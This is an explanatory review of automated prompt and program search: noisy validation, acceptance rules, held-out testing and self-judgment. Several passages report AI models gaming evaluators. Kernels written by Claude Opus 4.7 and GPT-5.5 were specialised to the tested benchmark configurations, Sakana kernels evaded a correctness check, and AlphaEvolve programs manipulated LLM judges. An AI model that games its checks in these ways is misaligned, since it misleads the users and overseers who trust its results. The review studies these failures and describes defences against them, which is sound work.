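GEPA and MIPROv2 are programs that improve prompts automatically. GEPA has a language model analyze failures and rewrite the instruction. It scores all the resulting candidates on the same validation set and returns the highest scorer. MIPROv2 generates a fixed list of instructions and searches among them.

With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On Banking77, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 items, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. MIPROv2 showed a smaller gap on Banking77, where its validation scores rose by 5 points with 16 items but the instructions it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original. The optimisers use these validation scores for selection, whereas GEPA's published results come from separate test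 sets.

A larger validation set did not help GEPA find better instructions, because it used up the budget. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 candidates with a 16-item set and only 9 with a 256-item set, and the real gains on TREC were about the same (18.5 and 19.0 points). The wider search seems to have made up for the less precise scores. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of instructions in both conditions, and the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points but required sixteen times as many evaluations. A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between testing candidates more carefully and testing more of them, and these results do not favor either choice in general.

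### Using the same cases again

Most systems reuse one selection set for a whole run, so a lucky score persists after the decision it influenced. In the runs with 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points over the first three generations and 13.6 points after the tenth. With 256 items, the inflation was close to zero at first and 1.7 points later.

Reuse also changes the score a new candidate has to beat. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 70%, but it scores 80% on the selection set. A candidate with a true accuracy of 75% will typically score about 75% and lose, even though it is better. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It should be weaker when the candidate is a light edit of the incumbent, because the two will get many of the same cases right and the candidate's score will probably be inflated too.

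Some of their evidence fits this idea. In 16-item runs, the search overstated the gain from changes adopted in the first generation by 9.1 points on average, close to the model's 9.0. It overstated the gain from later changes, which had to beat an incumbent already selected on the same items, by only 5.2 points, although the model for fresh items gives 9.7. A lucky incumbent would produce this pattern because it makes further lucky wins harder. However, the comparison does not isolate the cause, and it is unclear whether lock-in does much harm. About 14% of late candidates appeared better than the incumbent by less than 1.8 points, a margin too small to distinguish from no improvement.

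Lock-in might be useful when most rewrites are harmful, because the high score needed for acceptance keeps those out too. In one exploratory comparison with three runs on each side, drawing new cases in every generation raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33, but the final gain was 14.4 points, against 21.3 with reused cases. Three runs are too few to recommend reuse, but fresh cases evidently don't guarantee a better result.

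### Stored scores and repeated scores

If each score comes from a random sample of cases, the search can also retest the current best candidate whenever a new one appears. GEPA does this on a small batch before it runs a full validation, while FunSearch scores each program once and stores the result. Retesting makes no difference when the check is exact, as it is for cap sets.

*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) compares keeping the incumbent's stored score with scoring it again. A stored score that is high by chance remains until a candidate exceeds it, often partly by chance as well, so the recorded score drifts above the true quality. In a simulation where the noise was as large as the natural variation in quality, this gap grew from 2.0 standard deviations at 32 evaluations to 3.6 at 8,192. The search with stored scores still found better candidates than the search that rescored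 the incumbent, so an inflated score does not prove that a search was poor. In a small trial with language models, stored scores gave no such advantage within 400 evaluations.

Repeated scoring prevents this drift in the record, but a worse candidate sometimes wins a comparison and replaces a better incumbent. In the idealised version of Li's model, the search eventually settles where these losses balance the gains. Using four times as many cases per comparison only doubles the strength of selection. In tests where Claude models rewrote programs for packing bins and planning routes, larger batches of cases raised the quality reached after 150 steps in six of seven settings. Li's predictions of the quality level itself were wrong. For bin packing, they were too high when the Claude models edited the existing program and mostly too low when they wrote new ones.

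### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance adopts lucky candidates, a stricter rule might seem the obvious remedy. Hu and Tang tested three:

- A McNemar test looks only at cases where exactly one of the two instructions gives the right answer. It accepts the candidate if it wins so many of these that chance is an unlikely explanation.
- Select-then-confirm picks the winner on half of the cases and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
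- A calibrated gate uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much. It reduces each measured gain accordingly and accepts the best candidate only if its expected true gain and its measured gain are both positive.

The table gives the average held-out gain, in points, after complete runs with 16 selection items.

| Setting | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Calibrated gate |
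|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of these rules beat greedy acceptance overall. Averaged over the four settings, the calibrated gate ended 2.1 points behind it and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, and both differences could be due to chance. The McNemar test accepted only three changes across all 32 runs, which kept out harmful rewrites but missed most of the available gain on TREC.

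In single decisions with 16 fresh cases, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The gate did 0.77 points better, mainly by accepting fewer changes. This advantage vanished in complete runs, possibly because an incumbent whose score is high by luck is harder to replace, which already makes greedy acceptance more cautious. With a rule that adds more caution, the harm from rejecting improvements can then outweigh the benefit of avoiding mistakes.

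### PACE and SIREN

PACE, another strict rule, can stop testing a candidate as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes the test as a betting game in which each candidate starts with a stake of 1. When only one of the two programs gets a case right, the stake grows by half if that program is the candidate and halves if it is the incumbent. PACE accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20.

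For a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, the game is at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, no matter when the test stops. Reaching 20 takes at least eight wins, and eight in a row are enough (1.5⁸ is about 25.6). A set of 16 cases will rarely contain eight on which two similar programs differ, so PACE accepts almost nothing with so few cases. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 100 useless candidates may still accept five on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds when a search first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the cases across generations.

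ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, with 40 items for selection and 120 fresh items for checking. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large real gain. Under greedy acceptance, 30% to 42% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points, so PACE's main benefit there was avoiding useless changes.

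In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied from run to run. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of which had no real benefit, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE made almost no changes. Hu and Tang saw similar losses in their exploratory runs but not in the study with hypotheses fixed in advance.

These experiments suit a cautious rule because either one very large gain was available or none was. When ZayxShawn made the planted handicap milder, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. A cautious rule would probably miss more of the possible gain on a task such as TREC, where much of the Qwen2.5 models' progress came from several smaller changes.

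SIREN, described in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), corrects the score that researchers report after a search but does not affect which candidates the search keeps. The method starts with a shortlist from the search and a pool of cases that the search never used. It splits the pool at random, uses one half to give each candidate a weight, and calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. It does this ten times, then averages the results and calculates a margin of error.

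Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven open models on mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When random search had produced the shortlist, reporting the highest score on the pool gave a figure that was on average 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's figure almost exactly matched it. But the reference value used SIREN's own weighting, which favors SIREN in the comparison. The weights were also nearly equal: a candidate with 40% accuracy got only about 10% more weight than one with 30%. SIREN's figure was therefore close to the shortlist's average, and part of the 3.1 points was probably the winner's real advantage over that average. The researchers acknowledge that such gaps can reflect the choice of reporting rule as well as error.

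A search that uses PACE still needs fresh cases for an unbiased final score, and SIREN cannot bring back a good candidate that the search rejected, so neither method can replace the other.

A simpler way to check the final gain is to score only the first and the latest instruction on items the search has not used. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection items, the typical error of the search's own estimate was 15.5 points. Scoring the two instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used. The remaining error is still about as large as the average gain in those runs, so Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

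Separate cases can also help in choosing the final candidate. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) describes a search for formulations of logic problems that a solver can handle faster. For every search strategy tested, choosing the final version on separate validation problems gave a better speedup on held-out problems than keeping the fastest version from the search. If no version was faster than the original on the validation problems, the search returned the original.

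### Errors that more cases leave in place

All these remedies work only if the errors differ from case to case and cancel out on average. If an evaluator gives one kind of program 5 points too many on every case, this systematic error still adds 5 points to the program's average score after 16,000 cases.

Held-out cases do not reveal such an error if they share it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined searches that evolve the code around a language model. Selecting programs on validation data helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent overfitting, partly because some programs exploited regularities in how the benchmark's questions were made. The same regularities can appear in the search, validation and test questions, so a high held-out score does not rule out this kind of overfitting.

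The formula for the winner's curse counts a constant advantage of this kind towards s, as if it were a real difference. As the number of cases grows, h² approaches 1, and the search picks the wrongly favored programs more reliably. Similarly, if a model judge has a consistent bias toward longer answers, asking it about more cases makes its average verdict steadier but not more accurate.

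## When the search exploits the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator tests sorting programs on 16 lists and checks only that each output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass on these and any other lists, because an empty list has nothing out of order. This is *evaluator exploitation*, in which a candidate scores well because of a defect in the evaluator rather than by doing the task well.

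Selection noise can also make a score too high, but the error usually doesn't recur when the program is tested on newly drawn lists. A program may also be *overfitted*. If all 16 lists are short, the search may choose a method that is fast on short lists and slow on long ones. Its score is accurate for the lists tested, and testing it on a few long lists reveals the problem. The empty-list program, however, keeps its perfect score on lists of any length, so someone has to notice that the check is incomplete and add another, such as whether the output contains the same items as the input.

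Held-out tests therefore detect overfitting better than exploitation. Pelleriti and colleagues used AtCoder's private tests and found that two of the four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. But Oved and colleagues' program that scheduled only three of 300 transactions would probably have scored just as well on 300 new ones.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Most programs that output ordered lists produce them by sorting, so the check in the example works well on ordinary code. It can fail when a search generates thousands of programs and keeps those that pass.

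A search can exploit a defect in its evaluator without any intention to cheat. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 happens to trigger a defect that raises its score, perhaps through a mistake in the candidate's code. About five of 5,000 candidates will do this, and the chance that none will is below 1%. The evaluator ranks such a program above legitimate ones, so the search makes it a parent. Its descendants inherit the part that triggers the defect. If an edit removes that part, the score drops and the search discards the edit. Random sampling can also return an exploiting program, but it doesn't use that program to generate new candidates.

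### Kernels that recognise the benchmark

In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (August 2026), Gallego measured how often a search finds improvements that hold only under the conditions the evaluator tests. The search evolved *kernels*, small programs that apply the same calculation to many pieces of data at once on a graphics processor. The study used two suites of tasks written in Metal, Apple's language for graphics processors. Metal-Sci has 10 scientific computing tasks, such as simulating fluids, and allows small rounding errors. Metal-ZK has 12 cryptography tasks, where every bit of the output must be right.

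Each search lasted 10 to 15 rounds and kept a single parent, which was initially a working kernel. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 proposed a revised version. The evaluator ran this version on a few *configurations*, such as different problem sizes or parameter values, and returned its speed and accuracy on each to the model. The new version replaced the parent only if its score was higher. The score was the geometric mean of the kernel's speeds, each as a fraction of the most the hardware could achieve. A wrong result on any configuration reduced the score to zero.

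For every task, Gallego held out one configuration that the search never ran, which might have a new size, a new set of parameters or differently distributed data. The task descriptions required kernels to work for configurations in general. After the search, Gallego ran the final kernel on the held-out configuration and divided its score by the starting kernel's. A search counted as a win if its final kernel scored at least 5% higher than the starting kernel on the configurations used for selection. The win transferred if the final kernel was also correct and at least 5% better on the held-out configuration.

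The 65 completed searches produced 53 wins, and 16 of them (30%) did not transfer. The failures made up 9 of 32 wins in cryptography and 7 of 21 in scientific computing. Gallego examined all 16 kernels to find out why:

| Cause of failure | Wins | Example: speedup in selection | Same kernel, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuned for the tested configurations, slow elsewhere | 9 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
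| Wrong results outside the tested configurations | 2 | 36.5× | incorrect |
| Method suited only to the tested data or sizes | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the first example, a parameter called d was 2 in every selection configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for d = 2 and a slower general path for all other values. The held-out configuration had d = 3, so the kernel took the slow path and ran 10% slower than the starting kernel. The instructions prohibited hardcoding such values, but the code didn't violate this rule because it read d at runtime to choose a path.

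A kernel can also depend on the tested configurations without any visible branch. On another task, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine and made the kernel 2.10 times as fast. In the tested mode, each thread contained three copies of the subroutine. In the held-out mode, each contained 15, which used up the processor's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at about a third of its original speed. The model never mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of reasoning.

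The 30% figure is not a rate of cheating, because two of the 16 failures came from hardware limits and three look like ordinary overfitting. Excluding those five leaves 11 of 53 wins, or 21%. Even among the nine tuned kernels, seven ran at 0.88 to 1.01 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration, so their users would have lost little beyond the promised speedup. The sample is also small, with each combination of model and task run once, on one type of chip. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 44% for the 30% figure.

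The study's title notes that nobody asked the models to exploit the benchmark. But Claude Opus 4.7 described its d = 2 path as "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified one shortcut by noting that the benchmark sizes were known. A model asked once for a fast kernel might specialise it the same way, so selection may not be the only cause. In three searches that Gallego traced round by round, selection and held-out scores moved together until a specialised kernel became the parent. After that, the selection score kept rising, while the held-out score fell below its starting value or the kernel gave wrong results.

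### When the held-out test leaks

Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions mistakenly named the held-out configuration. Four winning kernels contained a special code path for it, and all four counted as successful transfers. The 30% figure therefore understates the specialisation.

Gallego then ran the three tasks again, with and without the disclosure. The special paths that depended on it disappeared when the descriptions no longer named the configuration. For one GPT-5.5 kernel, the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68. But removing the disclosure doesn't help if the model can guess the value. One kernel included a path for a standard cryptographic output length without the hint.

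A mathematical bound shows how little protection a few configurations give. Suppose the evaluator draws N configurations at random and the search receives k bits of feedback. With probability 1 − β, the final program's true average score is at most

B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

below its measured score, where B is the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores. If the search learns only whether each candidate beat its parent, ten rounds give ten bits. With three configurations and β = 0.05, the formula gives 1.33B, which is more than the whole range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing it to a tenth of B takes about 530 configurations. The models in Gallego's experiments also saw detailed speeds, which raises the number to about 67,000. The bound covers the worst possible search, so a real one may inflate its scores much less.

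Scores are easy to inflate when a program can recognise its test cases. Suppose large and small inputs are equally common in real use, but a pool of ten test cases contains six large inputs and four small. A program that gains 10 points on large inputs and loses 10 on small ones is no better on average in real use, but it averages 2 points higher on the pool. If the cases differ in many such ways, a search can add up small false gains from each.

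### Loopholes in mathematical checks

The loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues encountered in mathematics produced false scores. In the first problem of their project, they wanted a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. Measuring the overlap requires an integral, which their evaluator approximated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the approximation failed. The scores were impossibly high, since other mathematicians had already proved that the quantity cannot exceed 0.411. A known limit like this makes false scores easy to detect, but most tasks don't have one.

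They would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with fixed-width steps. A step function is constant on each interval, so a computer can find its overlap from a finite sum, with no gaps between sample points for a candidate to exploit. The same restriction worked well on several related problems. But it can require very fine steps, and one of the resulting record functions has 50,000.

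The search can also exploit rounding errors. One geometric problem was to place points so that they formed as few convex polygons of a given size as possible. If three points lie almost on a line, rounding can decide which way the line bends, which can change the count of polygons. The evaluator therefore gave a score of minus infinity to any arrangement in which two points were too close together or three formed too small a triangle. This closes the loophole but also rejects some valid arrangements.

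For kissing numbers, the evaluator could safely accept a tiny numerical error. Georgiev and colleagues scored an arrangement of spheres by their total overlap, which computer arithmetic rarely gives as exactly zero. A separate mathematical argument showed that if the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, an exact arrangement existed nearby. Without such a proof, a search can exploit whatever error the tolerance allows.

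A rigorous check can also lower the score of a valid candidate. Georgiev and colleagues looked for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. They could prove that the best object's volume was at least 1.81, but they estimated its true volume at 1.84.

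### Defects in test code and objectives

Code that tests other programs can also have ordinary bugs. In February 2025, Sakana AI corrected results from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved kernels for Nvidia graphics processors, after outside users found that some of the reported speedups were not real. The company acknowledged that the search had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check and still be timed.

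Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, lists three ways a search can exploit a score. In two of them, the evaluator correctly calculates a formula that doesn't express what the user wants. If the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise the easiest part and neglect the others. If the score subtracts penalties for broken rules, the search may still score higher by breaking them, as with the parcels left at the depot. The guide recommends lowering the weight of the overused part or raising the penalty substantially, and notes that setting the weights may take two or three trial runs.

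The remaining risk is that a candidate makes the evaluator itself return too high a score, for example through an unusual floating-point value or leaked test data. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because the numbers going into the formula are already wrong.

### Protecting the evaluator

Google Cloud recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. The evaluator should also confirm that a candidate has changed only the permitted part of the program, and should reject code that uses certain functions, such as those that inspect other code or reach the operating system. These checks add little overhead, although a ban may exclude some legitimate programs. They protect the test code from interference, but Gallego's specialised kernels were legal programs that responded to the configurations they received and didn't interfere with anything.

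Fixed random seeds give every candidate the same test cases, so no program wins by drawing easier ones. The guide also suggests running each candidate twice on the same input and comparing the outputs, which catches programs whose results depend on chance but doubles the computation needed for evaluation. A program that reliably exploits a defect in the evaluator will still pass, because its outputs match. A fixed seed also lets the search adapt to one particular set of cases, so the guide recommends testing the winners on held-out data.

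Running time can reveal a program that stores the answer instead of computing it. If a calculation that should take minutes finishes in microseconds, the program probably didn't do it. A program that stores the answer and also does some pointless work would pass this test, so the test catches only the simplest cases.

Another easy check is to search the code for branches that test configuration values. Gallego found that a simple text search could flag every winner that used an explicit branch. It would have missed the rewritten subroutine and a kernel that failed because one constant was wrong by five units in about 8.6 billion. Some flagged branches are also harmless. One Claude Opus 4.7 kernel had a separate, equally well-tuned path for each permitted value of a parameter, and its gain transferred.

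### Choosing held-out configurations

Testing on held-out configurations can catch specialised programs that inspecting the code would miss, but the test has to measure the right property, which for tuned kernels includes speed. Eight of Gallego's nine tuned kernels gave correct results on the held-out configuration but ran more slowly than the starting kernel, so a test of correctness alone would have passed all eight.

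The held-out configuration should also be hard to guess. For two of the scientific tasks, the models had written fast paths for power-of-two sizes, such as 256 and 1,024. The held-out sizes included 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two and so had no fast path. In another task, Gallego changed the distribution of the data instead of a parameter that the kernel could read. None of the kernels contained code to recognise the new distribution, although some used methods that worked poorly on it.

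Someone who knows the task has to choose the held-out configurations, and a single configuration reveals only certain weaknesses. A configuration also stops being held out if a team keeps changing the prompt and rerunning the search until the result on it improves.

### Searching for difficult cases

A computer can look for difficult test cases during the search. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, June 2026) does this for rules that pack items into bins as the items arrive. The search starts with a test set of five lists of items. A language model writes new packing rules, and every five generations a second evolutionary search, which uses no language model, changes the mix of item sizes to make the current best rule perform badly. The system adds the worst case found to the test set and rescores all its rules.

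A limit, ε, keeps each new mix close to one of the original five. Without it, the second search might produce cases that never occur in practice, but if ε is very small, the new cases hardly differ from the old ones.

The table shows average results for packing 5,000 items into bins of capacity 200, across five types of item-size distribution that differ from the original lists. Waste is the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. EoH, an earlier system, evolves packing rules on a fixed test set, and its variant EoH-S uses more varied cases. Best Fit is a simple traditional rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with enough room.

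| Method | Waste |
|---|---|
| EoH, 5 fixed lists | 4.78% |
| Best Fit, no search | 1.95% |
| EoH-S, 128 varied lists | 1.83% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.67% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.93% |

The rule that EoH evolved on five fixed lists wasted more than twice as many bins as a rule that needs no search. RAISE did much better from the same starting lists, but it did worse than Best Fit at two of the four settings of ε. If Liu and colleagues chose ε = 0.002 from these results, RAISE's lead at that setting is probably somewhat overstated. With ε = 0.002, RAISE beat Best Fit in nine of twelve combinations of bin capacity and number of items, and all three losses came with the shortest lists, of 1,000 items. EoH-S came close to RAISE by starting with many varied lists, which is simpler if a user has them.

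Difficult cases mainly protect against overfitting. The second search can change the item sizes but not how the evaluator counts bins. If a packing rule exploited a counting error, it would probably score well on every mix of sizes, and the second search could not expose it.

### Tracking a holdout during the search

A held-out test at the end of a search can show that the winner is poor, but by then a better candidate may be hard to identify. *CVEvolve* (Du, Yin and colleagues, May 2026), which develops programs that process scientific images, instead runs a held-out test after every round. A separate agent tests each new program in a temporary workspace and then deletes the holdout files, so the agent that writes the programs never sees them.

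In one experiment, the programs had to find bright spots called Bragg peaks in X-ray diffraction images. The search used one labelled image, and a second labelled image was the holdout. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of the real spots and reports few false ones. F1 rose to nearly 1 on the first image, but on the holdout it peaked in round 5 and dropped sharply after round 9. The researchers kept the program from round 5, which scored 0.788 on the holdout, compared with 0.298 for the baseline.

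That program was chosen for its holdout score, so 0.788 is probably a little too high. The researchers had also produced the two images by splitting the data from one scan in half, so the test gives little evidence of how the program would perform on another sample.

The best round can be hard to identify when few cases are held out. In a task that aligned images from two cameras, the holdout had only five image pairs. The held-out error was lowest in round 1, but Du and colleagues considered that result too noisy to trust. They chose round 3, where the errors on the search pairs and the held-out pairs were low and close together. In another alignment task with 809 pairs, a tenth of them held out, the two errors were nearly equal throughout the search. Tracking held-out error seems most useful when data are scarce, but it is also least reliable then.

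### The comparison with a model judge

External evaluators can be systematically wrong, and a search may find and amplify their errors. Showing that a model judge also has weaknesses is therefore not enough reason to reject it. A fair comparison would run two searches with equal effort, one guided by the model's own judgment and the other by the available external evaluator, and use an independent test to see which produces better candidates. For an essay's argument, there may be no external evaluator, and the alternatives are human judgment or no search.

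Some kinds of score are also easier to repair than others. The sorting evaluator needs one extra check, and then a computer can rescore every stored program. Georgiev and colleagues had more trouble in two experiments where the evaluation relied on a cheap language model. In one, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking questions of a model that knew it. The best programs eventually phrased their questions so that the model gave the function away. The researchers restricted the model to yes-or-no answers, which stopped the leak, but the answers were often wrong, especially for complicated functions.

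The other experiment was a logic puzzle in which language models played three guards with different rules about telling the truth. A correct strategy wins $110 every time. AlphaEvolve found one within minutes, but the strategy averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood its questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then produced questions that manipulated the guards into abandoning their roles, and these eventually earned the full $110. The evaluator had therefore scored a correct solution below a program that avoided the puzzle. A stronger model would probably have made fewer mistakes, but the researchers had used a cheap one because scoring each program took 72 calls.

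## What counts as a model's own judgment, and whether judging is easier than solving

Suppose a language model has answered a mathematics problem, and a search must decide without an answer key whether to keep the answer. A model can still supply a score in at least five ways, which discussions often don't distinguish.

| Signal | How it works | Outside information | Self-judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
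| Review in the same conversation | The model rereads its answer with its earlier reasoning in view | None beyond the wording of the request | Yes |
| Fresh verdict | The same model sees only the problem and the answer, in a new conversation | None beyond the wording of the request | Yes |
| Another model's verdict | A different or stronger model judges the answer | Whatever the other model learned that the first did not | No |
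| Reward model | A model trained on examples with known ratings or results gives a score | The human ratings, test results or answer keys behind its training | No |
| Agreement | The model answers many times, and a program counts how often each answer appears | None | Yes, in effect |

Agreement differs from the other signals because ordinary code counts the matching answers and the model isn't prompted to judge them. But the count depends only on what the generating model tends to write, so it can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

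Outside information can also influence a model's judgment in less obvious ways. A grader that reads a reference solution alongside a proof has the answer key in its prompt. A review loop that stops as soon as an answer matches the key depends on the key, even if the model writes all the reviews. If a model runs tests before giving its verdict, the useful part of the verdict comes from an external evaluator.

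### The argument in three premises

The case for letting self-judgment guide a search needs three premises:

1. The model recognises better answers more reliably than it produces them.
2. This remains true of the candidates that the search actually reaches.
3. The model's errors of judgment don't line up with what the search can vary.

The second premise matters because a search soon stops choosing among ordinary first drafts. After a hundred rounds, it is choosing among edited versions of its best programs, and a model that can spot a bad draft may be unable to tell two good programs apart. The third premise excludes cases such as a judge that prefers long answers in a search that can lengthen them. Testing this premise requires many rounds of selection.

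Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as it was for FunSearch's cap set of 512 points, which is why people tend to find the first premise plausible. But that check is easy because the computer follows an exact procedure, and a language model that reads the 512 points and calls them a cap set has not necessarily carried out any of the steps. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) similarly argue that a task's computational difficulty should matter little to a system that mostly retrieves something close to what it has seen before. The premise therefore needs to be tested by experiment.

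### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that makes the first premise measurable, the *generation–verification gap*:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, and J(f) is their average quality. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J(f) is the model's accuracy. The model g gives each answer a score, û_g, and the function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. With those weights, J(f[w(û_g)]) is the accuracy of the answers that score above the threshold. In self-judgment, f and g are the same model.

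Suppose a model answers one problem 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges each answer afresh, approving 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The approved answers include 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, and the gap is 24 points.

Now suppose the model is more lenient and also approves 80% of the wrong answers. It keeps 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so accuracy is again 40% and the gap is zero. If it approved 90% of the wrong answers, accuracy would fall to 37%.

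Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the model's approval rate for right answers to its approval rate for wrong ones. It therefore helps whenever the model approves right answers more often than wrong ones, a weaker condition than the first premise suggests. A model that is right 2% of the time and approves 60% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones has a positive gap, but filtering raises its accuracy to only 2.4%. A model can also judge accurately and have no gap. If it is right 90% of the time and approves every answer, its verdicts are correct 90% of the time, but filtering changes nothing.

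A model with 99% accuracy can gain only one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap. It divides the gain on each problem by the distance to a perfect score. In the first example, the relative gap is 24 points out of a possible 60, or 40%.

The formula applies to filtering the answers to each problem separately. Pooling answers across problems can make a model's judgment look useful when it isn't. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on an easy problem and 10% on a hard one, and it approves nearly all its answers to the easy problem and almost none to the hard one, whether or not they are right. About 90% of the approved answers in the pool are right, compared with 50% of all answers. But the approvals don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either problem, so they wouldn't help a search that works on one problem at a time.

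### Early studies of self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Rewording the request for a review did not raise accuracy above that of the first answers.

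Earlier studies had reported improvements from the same procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did this too, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the mathematics problems and GPT-3.5 to 89.7% on the commonsense questions. Stopping at a correct answer prevented the models from replacing it with a wrong one. Without this check, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on the mathematics problems more often than it corrected wrong ones.

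An evolutionary search would limit some of this damage, since it can keep both the old answer and the revision and choose between them. The experiment tests revising and judging together, so it provides weaker evidence about judging alone.

Stechly and colleagues separated the two by sending GPT-4's answers back to it in a new query. If GPT-4 rejected an answer, it wrote a critique and tried again with all the earlier attempts in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The tasks were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph coloring (giving linked points different colors), Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks), and a version of Blocksworld with disguised vocabulary. The table also shows the results when an exact checker picked from up to 15 independent answers.

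| Task | One answer | GPT-4 judges its own | Exact checker picks | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 15% | 19% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 97% | 0.5% |

The last two columns come from a test of GPT-4's verdicts alone, and they complicate the usual reading of this study as proof that GPT-4 couldn't judge. In Game of 24, 25% of all proposed solutions were right, compared with 72% of those GPT-4 approved, a gap of 47 points. In graph coloring the gap was negative, since 24% of all solutions were right but only 5 of the 30 (17%) that GPT-4 approved.

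The Game of 24 loop probably failed for other reasons. It used harder problems, on which only 5% of first answers were right. If GPT-4 has a 10% chance of approving each wrong answer, there is about an 80% chance that it will approve one of the first fifteen and stop. Its critiques also contained errors, which may have misled later attempts. A judge that is much better than chance can still be too weak for a long loop in which nearly every candidate is wrong.

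### Which tasks show a gap

Those results are out of date, since the models are from 2023. Song and colleagues tested somewhat newer models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added less than one percentage point. The small gain makes sense if recognising the right name or date takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

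On small sudoku puzzles, the same model's score rose from 9% to 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version did not improve, although the rules for checking a finished grid are the same for both, so an easy check evidently doesn't help if the model can't carry it out.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) qualifies the result on trivia. In experiments with synthetic facts, a gap between judging and solving does appear, but only within a certain range of training exposure to the facts, possibly because a model can recognise a half-learned fact before it can recall it.

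*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on a larger scale, using 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks. The judges reasoned in writing before each verdict. Filtering answers by these verdicts helped most on logic puzzles, sudoku and school mathematics, and less on common sense, science and general knowledge.

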